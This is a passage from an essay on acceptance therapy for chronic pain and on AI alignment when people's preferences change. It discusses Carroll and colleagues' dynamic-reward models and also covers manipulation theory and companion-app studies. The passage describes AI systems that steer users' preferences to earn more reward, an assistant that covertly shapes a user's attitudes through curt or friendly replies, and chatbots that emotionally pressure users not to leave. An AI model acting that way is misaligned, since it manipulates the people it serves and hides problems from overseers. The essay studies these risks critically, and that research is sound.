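If ACT works by teaching acceptance, the patients who became more accepting should be the ones whose lives improved. Castaño-Asins and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that goes through some intermediate change and a part that doesn't:

total effect = (a × b) + c.

Here *a* is how much more acceptance rose with ACT than without it, *b* is how much interference changed for each extra point of acceptance, and *c* is the effect of ACT on interference that acceptance doesn't account for. The estimate of *a* was large, at 31.66 points, but *b* was only −0.02 and not statistically different from zero. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives an indirect effect of about −0.62, while *c* was −1.08.

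Taken literally, this would mean that acceptance explained a little over a third of the 1.7-point advantage that ACT patients had six months after surgery. But the confidence interval for the indirect effect ran from −2.02 to 0.89, so acceptance may have explained all of the benefit or none of it. The trial was too small to show which, as Castaño-Asins and colleagues admit. They also mention other trials in which acceptance did seem to explain improvements in physical functioning.

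Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the acceptance questionnaire partly measures activity and so overlaps with the interference questionnaire. This overlap should make the two scores move together whether or not the therapy changed people's attitudes, so it is more surprising that the scores didn't.

### What happened after surgery

The patients' pain did improve after surgery. A year later, average severity was 2.83 in the ACT group and 4.37 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial had no group that went without surgery, so it can't prove that the operations caused the improvement, but severity had not improved in either group beforehand. Interference was 3.28 in the ACT group and 5.75 in the other, so pain still disrupted the ACT patients' lives less.

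The trial therefore tested acceptance as an addition to treating the cause. It doesn't support offering acceptance instead of surgery to people who could have both. Most usefully, it suggests that therapy can help people live with pain while they wait for treatment that may reduce it.

### Results from sixty trials

*Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* covers 60 trials with 6,692 participants. It examines what the training is supposed to change in people, such as acceptance, not how much pain they have.

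Acceptance did rise. People who had the training scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than control groups when it ended. The difference was 0.59 at follow-ups within six months of the start and 0.41 at later ones. The effect may therefore fade, though only a dozen trials followed people for that long.

However, training did not significantly increase committed action, which means persisting with what matters to you even when it is hard (0.12 after training and 0.18 in the long run). People also did not live more in line with their values, and that estimate was slightly negative (−0.17). This may mean that people learn to say they accept their pain without doing anything differently. But only four trials measured each outcome, and the values estimate rests on 134 people. A small improvement in committed action is quite compatible with the data.

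The training's effect on acceptance scores was larger against active controls, such as relaxation or physiotherapy (0.84), than against inactive ones, such as waiting lists (0.69). If scores had risen only because people enjoyed the attention, the effect should have been smaller against active controls. On broader questionnaires about psychological flexibility, however, the effect against active controls was only 0.38. I would not rely heavily on either comparison, because the trials varied so much.

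For someone who already has a physiotherapist, a more useful split is between training given alone and training combined with something else, such as exercise. When people had acceptance or mindfulness training alone, their acceptance rose by 0.90 standard deviations more than in the control groups. In the six trials of combined training, the difference was only 0.11. Perhaps exercise gets people back to their normal activities on its own, which raises their scores on the acceptance questionnaire.

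The reviewers judged 53 of the 60 trials to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the trials measured outcomes, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. This bias is hard to avoid when the outcome is an attitude, because patients know whether they have spent eight weeks learning to accept pain and which answers are expected of them at the end. A course that taught people only to talk about their pain in a more accepting way would produce some of the same results.

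An overview of earlier reviews of ACT, cited by Castaño-Asins and colleagues, found fairly consistent benefits for daily functioning, anxiety and depression, but smaller and less reliable effects on pain intensity.

### How far sensation and attitude separate, and for whom

How much acceptance training reduces suffering without changing the pain itself depends on who is in pain. Healthy beginners can make a brief pain feel less bad, but it usually feels a little weaker too, and sham training or a health course may work equally well. Long-term meditators show a wider gap between how strong pain is and how bad it feels, though they may have been unusual before they started. Patients with chronic pain show the widest gap, with their lives improving while their pain stays about as severe. They also have the most to gain, because fear, low mood and lost activities can build up over years of pain,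 and all of these can change even if the pain does not.

The Barcelona trial admitted only patients who were anxious, depressed, afraid to move or inclined to catastrophise, and 87 per cent of them had at least two of these problems. If the woman's back pain frightens her or keeps her at home, she resembles these patients, and coaching could change how she responds to it. If she is in pain but already calm about it, coaching can change much less, and she has more reason to spend her time on treatments for her back.

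An assistant could fairly tell her that people who take such courses usually say they accept their pain more, and that many feel less distressed and do more, though their pain often stays about as strong. It should add that researchers don't know how much of this comes from acceptance and how much from company and encouragement. A chatbot can offer the exercises but not a weekly group of other people with bad backs, and she can't learn from the trials how much she would lose without one.

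## Which judgment counts, the person's before the change or after it?

Suppose the woman with back pain thinks "acceptance" is a polite word for giving up, and would be angry to learn that her assistant was steering her towards it. She then takes a course in acceptance, and afterwards she minds the pain much less and wishes she had started years ago. The assistant should have left her alone according to her earlier judgment, but pushed harder according to her later one.

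Developers can't simply go by the person's judgment after the change, because the assistant helps shape that judgment. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues at UC Berkeley model the problem mathematically.

### A model in which the judge can change

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to how good that step was. The system tries to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function never changes, so an MDP suits people whose wishes don't change either.

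Carroll and colleagues drop that restriction. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- **S** is the set of states the world can be in, such as the condition of the woman's back.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the system.
- **Θ** is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each state of mind, θ, covers anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her desires, beliefs and moods.
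- **T** gives the probability that an action will lead to any particular new state of the world and new state of mind.
- **R(s, a, s′; θ)** is the value that a person in state of mind θ puts on action a when the world goes from s to s′. Each θ has its own reward function.

In this model, people can judge a step that happens while they are in a different state of mind. A sober man may want his friends to ignore whatever he asks for when drunk, but he may disagree once he is drunk.

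Developers therefore have to decide which state of mind judges each step. Over n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1, they could train the system to maximise any of these totals:

- **Real-time reward**, Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), in which she judges each step as she is at the time.
- **Initial reward**, Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), in which she judges every step as she was at the start.
- **Final reward**, Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ), in which she judges every step as she is at the end.

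Sometimes one plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, which makes it the natural choice. When no such plan exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

### An illustration with invented numbers

At each step, the assistant either treats the cause of the woman's pain or soothes her by coaching her to mind it less. She is either resisting the pain or accepting it, and she values the two actions like this:

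| Her state of mind | Treating | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | +2 | −5 |
| Accepting | +2 | +6 |

Soothing makes her accepting at the next step, and treating returns her to resisting. She starts out resisting, and the assistant plans five steps ahead. These are the totals for the two simplest plans, and no mixture of treating and soothing beats the better of the two:

| Objective | Always treat | Always soothe |
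|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 | −5 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 19 |
| Initial reward | 10 | 5 × −5 = −25 |
| Final reward | 10 | 5 × 6 = 30 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous, because the resisting woman wants treatment at every step and the accepting woman wants soothing at every step.

Under real-time reward, the answer also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over two steps, treating scores 4 and soothing scores 1. Over three, soothing scores 7 and treating scores 6, because the later steps make up for the bad first one. If the first step is much worse, the assistant has to plan further ahead before it chooses soothing. Even if the resisting woman valued soothing at −500, a real-time system would choose it when planning 127 steps ahead, which is less than two and a half years of weekly sessions. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the change of mind is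 permanent, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will bring the change about if average reward after it is higher than the best average without it.

Final reward gives her earlier judgment no weight. Even when planning only one step, the assistant would soothe her, because by the end of that step she would be accepting and would value it at +6.

Initial reward protects the woman who starts out resisting. But if she is already accepting when the developers ask for her views, soothing wins 30 to 10. If a new symptom later makes her resist again, the assistant would coach her back into acceptance, because it still goes by what she thought on the first day. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie endorses some unhealthy thought patterns when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns,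 even if he would have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, since by then he may want the chatbot to keep encouraging them.

Initial reward also doesn't guarantee that a system will leave people's attitudes alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

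Carroll and colleagues think existing training methods roughly match these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks over time resembles real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward, because an answer can change the reader's mind before they rate it. Learning someone's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them over a long period corresponds to initial reward. The matches are loose because the designers of these methods mostly weren't thinking about how preferences change.

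### The same numbers for an incurable condition

Now suppose that nothing can be done for the woman's back. "Treating" now means sending her for another round of tests and procedures, which she values at +2 because each round gives her a little hope. The hope also makes her fight the pain again. She still dislikes the idea of coaching just as much, and still values it just as much once she has learned to accept the pain.

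The numbers and totals are the same as before. But this time many people would want the assistant to soothe her, and the score of 19 to 10 looks right.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with two stories. A recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. Diana is on the couch with her phone and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her, but if it nudges her into exercising, she will feel energetic and be in favour of nudges, even ones that come when she is tired. Before the change, both Bob and Diana value the system's influence at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards, both value them at 100 and −100. Most people would accept Bob's judgment from before the change, but many would accept Diana's from after it. A rule based only on these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so developers can't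 use such a rule to work out which influence is legitimate.

One could object that the numbers for the woman's back leave out the most important fact, whether treatment works. Suppose five treatments would heal her back, and she would value a healed back at an extra 40 in either state of mind. Treating would then score 50 and beat soothing on all three objectives, so the ambiguity would disappear. But if she valued a healed back at only an extra 15, soothing would still score higher on final reward, by 30 to 25.

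A fuller description can therefore settle some cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are incomplete, but they doubt that developers could collect every fact that matters, especially for a system that people use in many different situations. More medical detail wouldn't settle the case of the grieving widower, since no treatment would bring his wife back.

### Is real-time reward right after all?

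Someone might defend real-time reward even in the curable case. The woman is content with soothing for four of the five steps, and she is the one living through them, so a defender could ask why one bad step at the beginning should outweigh the other four.

The sum of 19 assumes that her −5 when resisting and her +6 when accepting are on the same scale, which is as doubtful as assuming that two different people's scores are. Carroll and colleagues show the danger with a case where both of a person's selves agree. In her ordinary state of mind, she values being left alone at 5 and the system's influence at 0. The influence puts her in a state where she values them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states. But over five steps, leaving her alone scores 25 on real-time reward, while influencing her at every step except the last scores 85. The system therefore acts against the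 preference she holds in both states, because she scores both options higher once she has been altered.

A defender might say that Bob's numbers must be wrong, because if he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have given it a score low enough to outweigh all the years he would later spend enjoying it. But the later Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. Real-time reward would also favour slipping Arneson the pill if his new desires were easy enough to satisfy for long enough.

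### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight objectives in all. Applying them to the curable case requires an assumption about what would happen without the assistant. Suppose the woman's doctors would keep treating her.

| Notion | Who judges each step | Choice if she starts out resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Soothe |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Soothe |
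| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Treat |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at that step without the system | Treat |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at that step, but the system may not alter how her state of mind develops | Treat |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, looking only at the next step | Treat |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the developers choose | Depends on their choice |
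| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach, each with a veto | Treat |

Real-time and final reward fail by encouraging the system to change the judge, and initial reward by holding people to views they have outgrown.

Natural shifts reward allows for people changing on their own, but they don't always change for the better. If the woman would have grown bitter without help, the assistant has to serve her bitterness. The rule can also still lead an assistant to influence people badly. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant pushes him into poetry under this rule too.

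Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether. This would stop a recommender system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also stop a therapy chatbot from giving therapy. In most of the paper's examples, a system following this rule may not act at all.

A system with a myopic objective can't plan to change people to get more reward later. In the example, it treats the woman if she is resisting and soothes her if she is accepting, so it doesn't move her from one attitude to the other. But it would also avoid recommending physiotherapy that hurts for two weeks before it helps, and it would recommend clickbait, which people enjoy at first and then come to resent. Developers may not know whether their system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on how long people would watch in that session. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly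 retraining such a system on its own results can, under favourable conditions, produce the same behaviour as long-term planning.

Privileged reward works well if the developers pick the right state of mind. Some philosophers have suggested using the judgment of an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody has ever been in that state, so developers would have to guess what such a person would say about back pain, and in effect they would be answering the original question themselves.

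ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. A plan π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan improves on for some states of mind without being worse for others. The rule allows influence if all of a person's possible selves would welcome it. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook would rather be a cook and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but both think that staying stuck would be worst, so an assistant may encourage Taylor to take up either career.

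The woman's two selves agree on less, and the result depends heavily on what counts as inaction, because ParetoUD mostly protects whatever would have happened anyway. If her doctors would otherwise keep treating her, the assistant may only treat, because the resisting self thinks every session of soothing makes things worse. If they would otherwise only soothe her, the assistant may only soothe, because the accepting self thinks every treatment makes things worse. If nothing would happen, and both selves value that at 0, the assistant may either treat her five times or treat her four times and soothe her once. A second session of soothing would lower the resisting self's total to −4, below the value of inaction.

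The veto also extends to the judgments a person would make in any state of mind the system *could* produce, including states nobody would want to be in. If enough bad advice could convince the woman that her pain was a deserved punishment, the judgment she would make in that state would count against treating it.

### Informed preferences

A resisting person's −5 may be based on a mistake. Perhaps the woman thinks that learning acceptance means giving up her place on the surgery waiting list. If the assistant told her about the patients in Barcelona, who had acceptance training while waiting for their operations, she might change her mind about coaching before having any.

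*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that aim at *informed preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. The idea works when preferences change only because people learn things, since the later judgment then rests on better information and should count for more than the earlier one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because people's values can also change in other ways. Values may drift or adapt to a bad environment, or people may deliberately take up a new way of life. In such cases nobody can say that the later preferences are better informed. The woman might know everything about her back and acceptance training and still want different things before and after the course.

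They would rather developers stopped treating preferences as the target and aimed for the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what people want. It accepts that some choices are hard because neither option is better, and it helps people make an informed choice without trying to optimise their lives. It also lets people's values grow and change in acceptable ways without manipulating them.

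For the woman, this leads to much the same advice as the self-determination view. But the word "acceptable" still needs explaining. If a client were sinking into despair, one human assistant might consider it part of the job to press a little, while another would call that meddling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to settle such standards collectively. That is reasonable, but it leaves developers without an answer for now.

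### Limits on how a person may change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further into which changes are acceptable. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the claim that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system can't avoid influencing them. They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** People have momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values, and these can conflict. The total conflict over time, Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ), must stay below a set level. D measures the disagreement at each step, given the person's situation and beliefs, and γ lets developers discount the distant future.
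- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence.** The system may move someone's preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.
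- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

In the worked example, reflective endorsement doesn't help choose between soothing the woman and treating her. If the assistant soothes her throughout, she ends up accepting and approves of having been soothed, but if it treats her throughout, she ends up resisting and approves of having been treated. Both plans pass because Kanwal and Tran use the judgment she makes in her final state of mind.

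Making a person more internally coherent can help or harm her. A woman who wants to enjoy her garden but can think only about her pain is in conflict, and coaching might resolve that. But she may also be tired of doctors and still determined to get a diagnosis, and a system could resolve that conflict by wearing down her determination.

Bounded influence limits soothing. If the distance between resisting and accepting is 1 and the baseline is continued treatment, soothing at all five steps uses 5 units of influence. If the developers allow 2, the assistant may soothe her only twice. The same limit applies even if her condition is incurable and more coaching would help her. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination.

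Epistemic integrity is more useful because it distinguishes the curable case from the incurable one. Suppose the coaching works by encouraging the woman to believe that nothing more can be done for her back. The assistant breaks the rule only if that belief is false. But the rule doesn't apply to coaching that changes what she wants without giving her false beliefs.

Empowerment adds the sensible precaution that an assistant unsure of her wishes shouldn't coach her in a way that leads her to give up her place on the waiting list. Together these limits would prevent more harm than any one of the eight objectives. But the developers would still have to choose the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure conflict or influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are partly moral and that their five limits are one possible set.

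### Does being glad afterwards count as evidence?

Governments have faced a similar question about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice so that people are more likely to choose well. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards, "as judged by themselves". The relevant judgment is the one people would make if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational biases.

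In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) explains why this test goes wrong when a nudge changes people's values. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers to stay childless into adopting a child. The new parent soon loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But the government has pushed someone towards a goal they didn't have, knowing that they would come to have it.

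Pettigrew also retells an example by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she'd had a different one. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a poor reason to conceive now.

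Deborah's later approval comes from an attachment that the decision itself created, so it is very weak evidence of whether the decision was good. The same can be true of approval after acceptance coaching. Suppose, using invented figures, that coaching has an even chance of helping someone, and that 90 per cent of the people it helps say they are glad of it. If only 30 per cent of those it doesn't help say the same, then hearing that someone is glad should raise the chance that it helped them from 50 to 75 per cent. But coaching might also teach people to take a kinder view of whatever happens to them, including the coaching. If 85 per cent of those it doesn't help also say they are glad, the chance rises only to about 51 per cent.

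The later judgment can also fail to settle the question, because people might be happy with whatever they had done. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing decisions for this reason. The woman might be glad to have learned acceptance, but she might also be glad to have kept fighting and gotten a diagnosis.

One solution is to require people's approval both before and after the change. The reluctant parent and Deborah both object beforehand, so neither nudge would pass. Soothing also fails in the worked example, because the resisting woman scores it at −25. Like ParetoUD, this solution protects people from influence that creates its own approval, although it consults only the selves a person actually has. It also shares ParetoUD's drawback, because if the resisting woman's condition is incurable, she can refuse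 the coaching that would have helped her most.

It may help to consider what she would want under ideal conditions, since she might drop her objection if she were better informed. But someone has to decide what the ideal conditions are. Pettigrew points out that philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to care less about one's distant future, so they also disagree about whether a nudge to save more for a pension passes this test. The disagreement about pain is similar. If developers agreed with Epictetus that distress about pain is a mistake, they would remove that mistake from their imagined version of the woman, and she would then consent to almost any amount of coaching.

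Pettigrew doesn't think that asking before and after is quite the right test either, and draws on an earlier theory in which people make such choices by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves. In the worked example, if the accepting woman's judgment has weight w and the resisting woman's has weight 1 − w, each session of soothing is worth 6w − 5(1 − w). Treatment is worth 2, so soothing is better when w is more than 7/11, or about 64 per cent. The formula makes the disagreement precise but doesn't determine what w should be. Carroll and colleagues add that if people choose new weights at every decision, they may keep abandoning their own plans. For example, the woman might give her accepting self half the weight today and nearly all of it after a month of coaching.

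However, her earlier judgment shouldn't always take priority. Before the course, she has never experienced what she is objecting to, and she may be wrong about what it is like. What she says afterwards is good evidence when it reports something she has learned. She might say that she expected acceptance to feel like defeat and it didn't, or that she now sleeps through the night, which she had wanted all along. The assistant could pass such reports on to people who are still deciding, and they could judge the reports by their own standards.

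It is different if she says she no longer cares about getting a diagnosis. That may be a relief to her, and she may have good reasons for it. But her not caring now is no evidence that she was wrong to care before the coaching. Developers would also learn more by asking whether she is glad the assistant steered her towards acceptance than by asking only whether she is glad to feel it. She could easily be pleased with how she feels and still think the assistant should have asked her first.

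## Are attitudes easier for an AI system to manipulate than experiences?

Suppose the assistant never mentions acceptance to the woman with back pain. Instead, it gives short, flat answers when she complains about her back and long, friendly ones when she describes a good day. After three months she complains less, minds the pain less and gives the assistant high ratings. Most people would call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulation, but developers need some answer if they want to forbid it without also forbidding ordinary coaching.

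### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting them. Lying is one method, as when someone gets their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. Exploiting someone's guilt or desire also counts, as long as they don't notice.

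This definition fits the short and friendly answers well, but it leaves out a lot of manipulation that is hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among its ordinary examples. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics openly have usually tried to hide them and failed, but that is hard to believe of a teenager who nags for a new phone.

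Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is closer to trickery. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make people fall short of them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and groundless jealousy. In Anne Barnhill's version, the change is also typically not in the person's own interest.

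Other philosophers think that at least some manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

### Coaching that is requested, disclosed or hidden

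These accounts give different verdicts on acceptance coaching:

| How the coaching happens | Is it hidden influence? | Is it trickery? | Is it pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman asks for it | No, if she understands how it works | Only if it gives her false beliefs or unsuitable feelings | Only if the assistant makes it awkward to stop |
| The assistant suggests it and says why | No | Only if it gives her false beliefs or unsuitable feelings | Yes, if the assistant keeps on after she refuses |
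| The assistant does it without telling her | Yes, if it exploits a weakness such as her wish for approval | Depends on how much she ought to mind her pain | Only if she senses that complaining has a cost |

Even coaching she asked for can become manipulative. The assistant might falsely tell her that nothing else will help, or sound so disappointed by her bad weeks that she starts to hide them.

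The trickery account is the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide which feelings suit the woman's situation. If Epictetus was right that distress about pain is always a mistake, secretly coaching her out of it would bring her closer to the ideal, so it wouldn't be manipulation. On Barnhill's version, developers would need to know whether minding the pain less is in her interest, and the experience view and the attitude view partly disagree about that. Developers can look for hidden influence or pressure without settling that question first.

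Acceptance coaching also works partly through images. Some therapists give patients a "Chinese handcuff", a woven straw tube that grips the fingers more tightly the harder they pull. The tube illustrates how fighting pain can backfire, but it isn't an argument. If every non-rational influence were manipulation, the tube would be manipulative, and so would graphic pictures of what smoking does to people. The encyclopedia's entry treats such pictures as a reason to doubt that definition. The woman can at least ask whether her pain really is like the tube, whereas she can't question a pattern of answers that she hasn't noticed.

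Developers might reply that an assistant can't talk to people about pain without affecting how they feel about it, so it may as well affect them for the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with a story. Jones is going to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did.

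A harder problem is that Susser and colleagues' definition requires an intention. An assistant trained on weekly ratings might learn to give short answers to complaints because ratings then improved, even if no developer wanted this. Under the definition, nobody would have manipulated the woman, though the effect on her would be the same. It seems sensible for developers to look for covert effects whether or not anyone intended them.

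### Why attitudes look more exposed

Attitudes seem easier to manipulate, for three reasons. First, an assistant can change them just by talking, whereas to change the sensation in the woman's back it usually needs a surgeon, a pharmacist or a physiotherapist. Second, any of those people might notice that something is wrong. Third, attitudes are hard to check. A scan may show whether a slipped disc has healed, but the only way to find out how much she minds the pain is to ask her, and the assistant may have influenced her answer.

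The last reason is the most serious. If the assistant arranges a bad treatment, her back still hurts and she says so. If it manipulates her into not minding the pain, she stops making the complaints that would have alerted her doctors or the developers.

The first two reasons also apply to experiences. Talking can change sensations too. Volunteers rated heat as slightly less intense, for example, after a few minutes' instruction in accepting it. And others learn whether someone is in pain, like whether they mind it, mainly from what that person says. So these reasons mostly show that both attitudes and experiences are easier to manipulate than physical causes such as a damaged disc.

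The point about complaints also applies to some ways of changing experience. A heavily sedated patient doesn't complain much, and the grieving mother who wrongly believed her child had been found wouldn't either, at least until she learned the truth. But the woman with back pain could take a painkiller and still want her back treated, whereas changing her attitude may also remove that wish.

### How companion apps manipulate feelings

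Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, already manipulate what people feel. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

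In a test of these tactics, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain farewell stayed for 16 more seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who were told by the chatbot that it wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain one. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra activity, but enjoyment didn't.

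So a chatbot can change what people feel and do with a single message. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite about it, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. This supports the point about complaints, because people could still object to tactics that irritated them without changing what they wanted.

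### Does acceptance make people harder to manipulate?

A defender of acceptance training can argue that it protects people. Someone who can feel guilty or curious without acting on it can close the app. Someone who can bear a bad day of back pain is less vulnerable to anyone selling quick relief. If coaching teaches someone a skill, she can decide when to use it and may end up with more control over herself than before.

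This is plausible for people who have practised for a long time, but a small experiment suggests that a brief lesson in acceptance may leave people open to pressure. In *The Impact of Demand Characteristics on Brief Acceptance- and Control-Based Interventions*, Roche, Forsyth and Maher (2007) asked 20 students to hold a hand in water at one degree Celsius until it was no longer comfortable. An experimenter then read each student a script for about eight minutes. Half of the students heard that trying to control thoughts and feelings doesn't work and that they should accept them, and tried out a Chinese finger trap. The others heard that they should master their thoughts and feelings through determination, and got a puzzle that rewards persistence.

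The students then put their hands back in the water. For half of each group, the experimenter sat less than a metre away, kept eye contact and said, "It is important that you do your best for me." For the rest, she sat 2.4 metres away, hardly looked at them and made no such request. These are the average times in seconds:

| Instructions and setting | Before the script | Just after | Ten minutes later |
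|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, with pressure | 68 | 143 | 171 |
| Acceptance, without pressure | 51 | 45 | 34 |
| Control, with pressure | 42 | 62 | 85 |
| Control, without pressure | 38 | 75 | 70 |

Social pressure increased endurance the most, and its effect was larger among students who had learned acceptance. Averaged over the two later attempts, the acceptance students under pressure kept their hands in 89 seconds longer than on their first attempt, while those without pressure lasted 11 seconds less. Students who had learned control improved by just over 30 seconds with or without pressure.

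The pressure had no detectable effect on how intense or unpleasant the students said the pain was. An earlier study by Steven Hayes and colleagues had also found that acceptance instructions increased endurance without reducing pain ratings. ACT researchers can read this as a success, but Roche and colleagues suggest that people may endure more because they want to please the person who taught them. Anxiety didn't fall as much after the acceptance script as after the control script, so the students who lasted longest weren't obviously more at ease.

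Each group had only five students, so one or two unusually tough people could have produced much of this. The test of whether pressure affected the two kinds of instruction differently over time narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). An eight-minute script is also a poor stand-in for a course of therapy, and ACT therapists explicitly try to stop clients from working to please them.

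Still, developers should check whether users are acting to please the assistant. On a measure of activity, a woman who goes back to work to please her assistant would look much like one who has accepted her pain, but she would probably stop working once the assistant was gone. The polite users in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggest that software can exert this kind of pressure, although nobody in the experiment was in pain.

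### A virtual coach for veterans

A pilot trial with US veterans comes closest to directly testing automated acceptance coaching. Reilly, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Coach–Guided Online Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Chronic Pain*, assigned 20 veterans with chronic pain to a seven-week online course and 22 to a waiting list with their usual care. An animated figure called Coach Anne presented the course in weekly sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. The veterans mostly chose from set replies, so the program was much less flexible than a current chatbot.

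The coached group's median score for pain acceptance rose from 66 to 80 out of 120, while the waiting-list group's went from 80 to 82. Coaching may not explain all of the rise, because the coached veterans started lower, and people who score unusually low on a questionnaire tend to score closer to average the next time. Reilly and colleagues tested for changes within each group but didn't test whether one group had changed more than the other. The trial was designed mainly to find out whether veterans would use and like the course, and most did.

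On the half of the acceptance questionnaire about getting on with life despite pain, scores rose from 27.5 to 36. On the half about willingness to have pain, which comes closer to measuring how much people mind it, scores rose only from 38.5 to 41.5, which could easily be chance. Pain severity didn't change significantly either. So even if Anne caused the improvement, people may have done more without minding their pain any less.

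The veterans had volunteered for a course in living with pain and knew what it was for. One remarked that it was silly to ask whether Anne respected or liked them, since she wasn't a real person. But the researchers gave only the waiting-list group a list of other available pain treatments. This is reasonable in a trial but would be a problem in a product. An assistant that teaches acceptance and never mentions the alternatives can influence people by omission, even if everything it says is true.

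### When people get support they didn't choose

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined requested and unrequested emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which reports three studies with 1,951 people in total. In all three, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. One study was a survey that ended with this question. In the other two, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human stranger, regardless of their preference.

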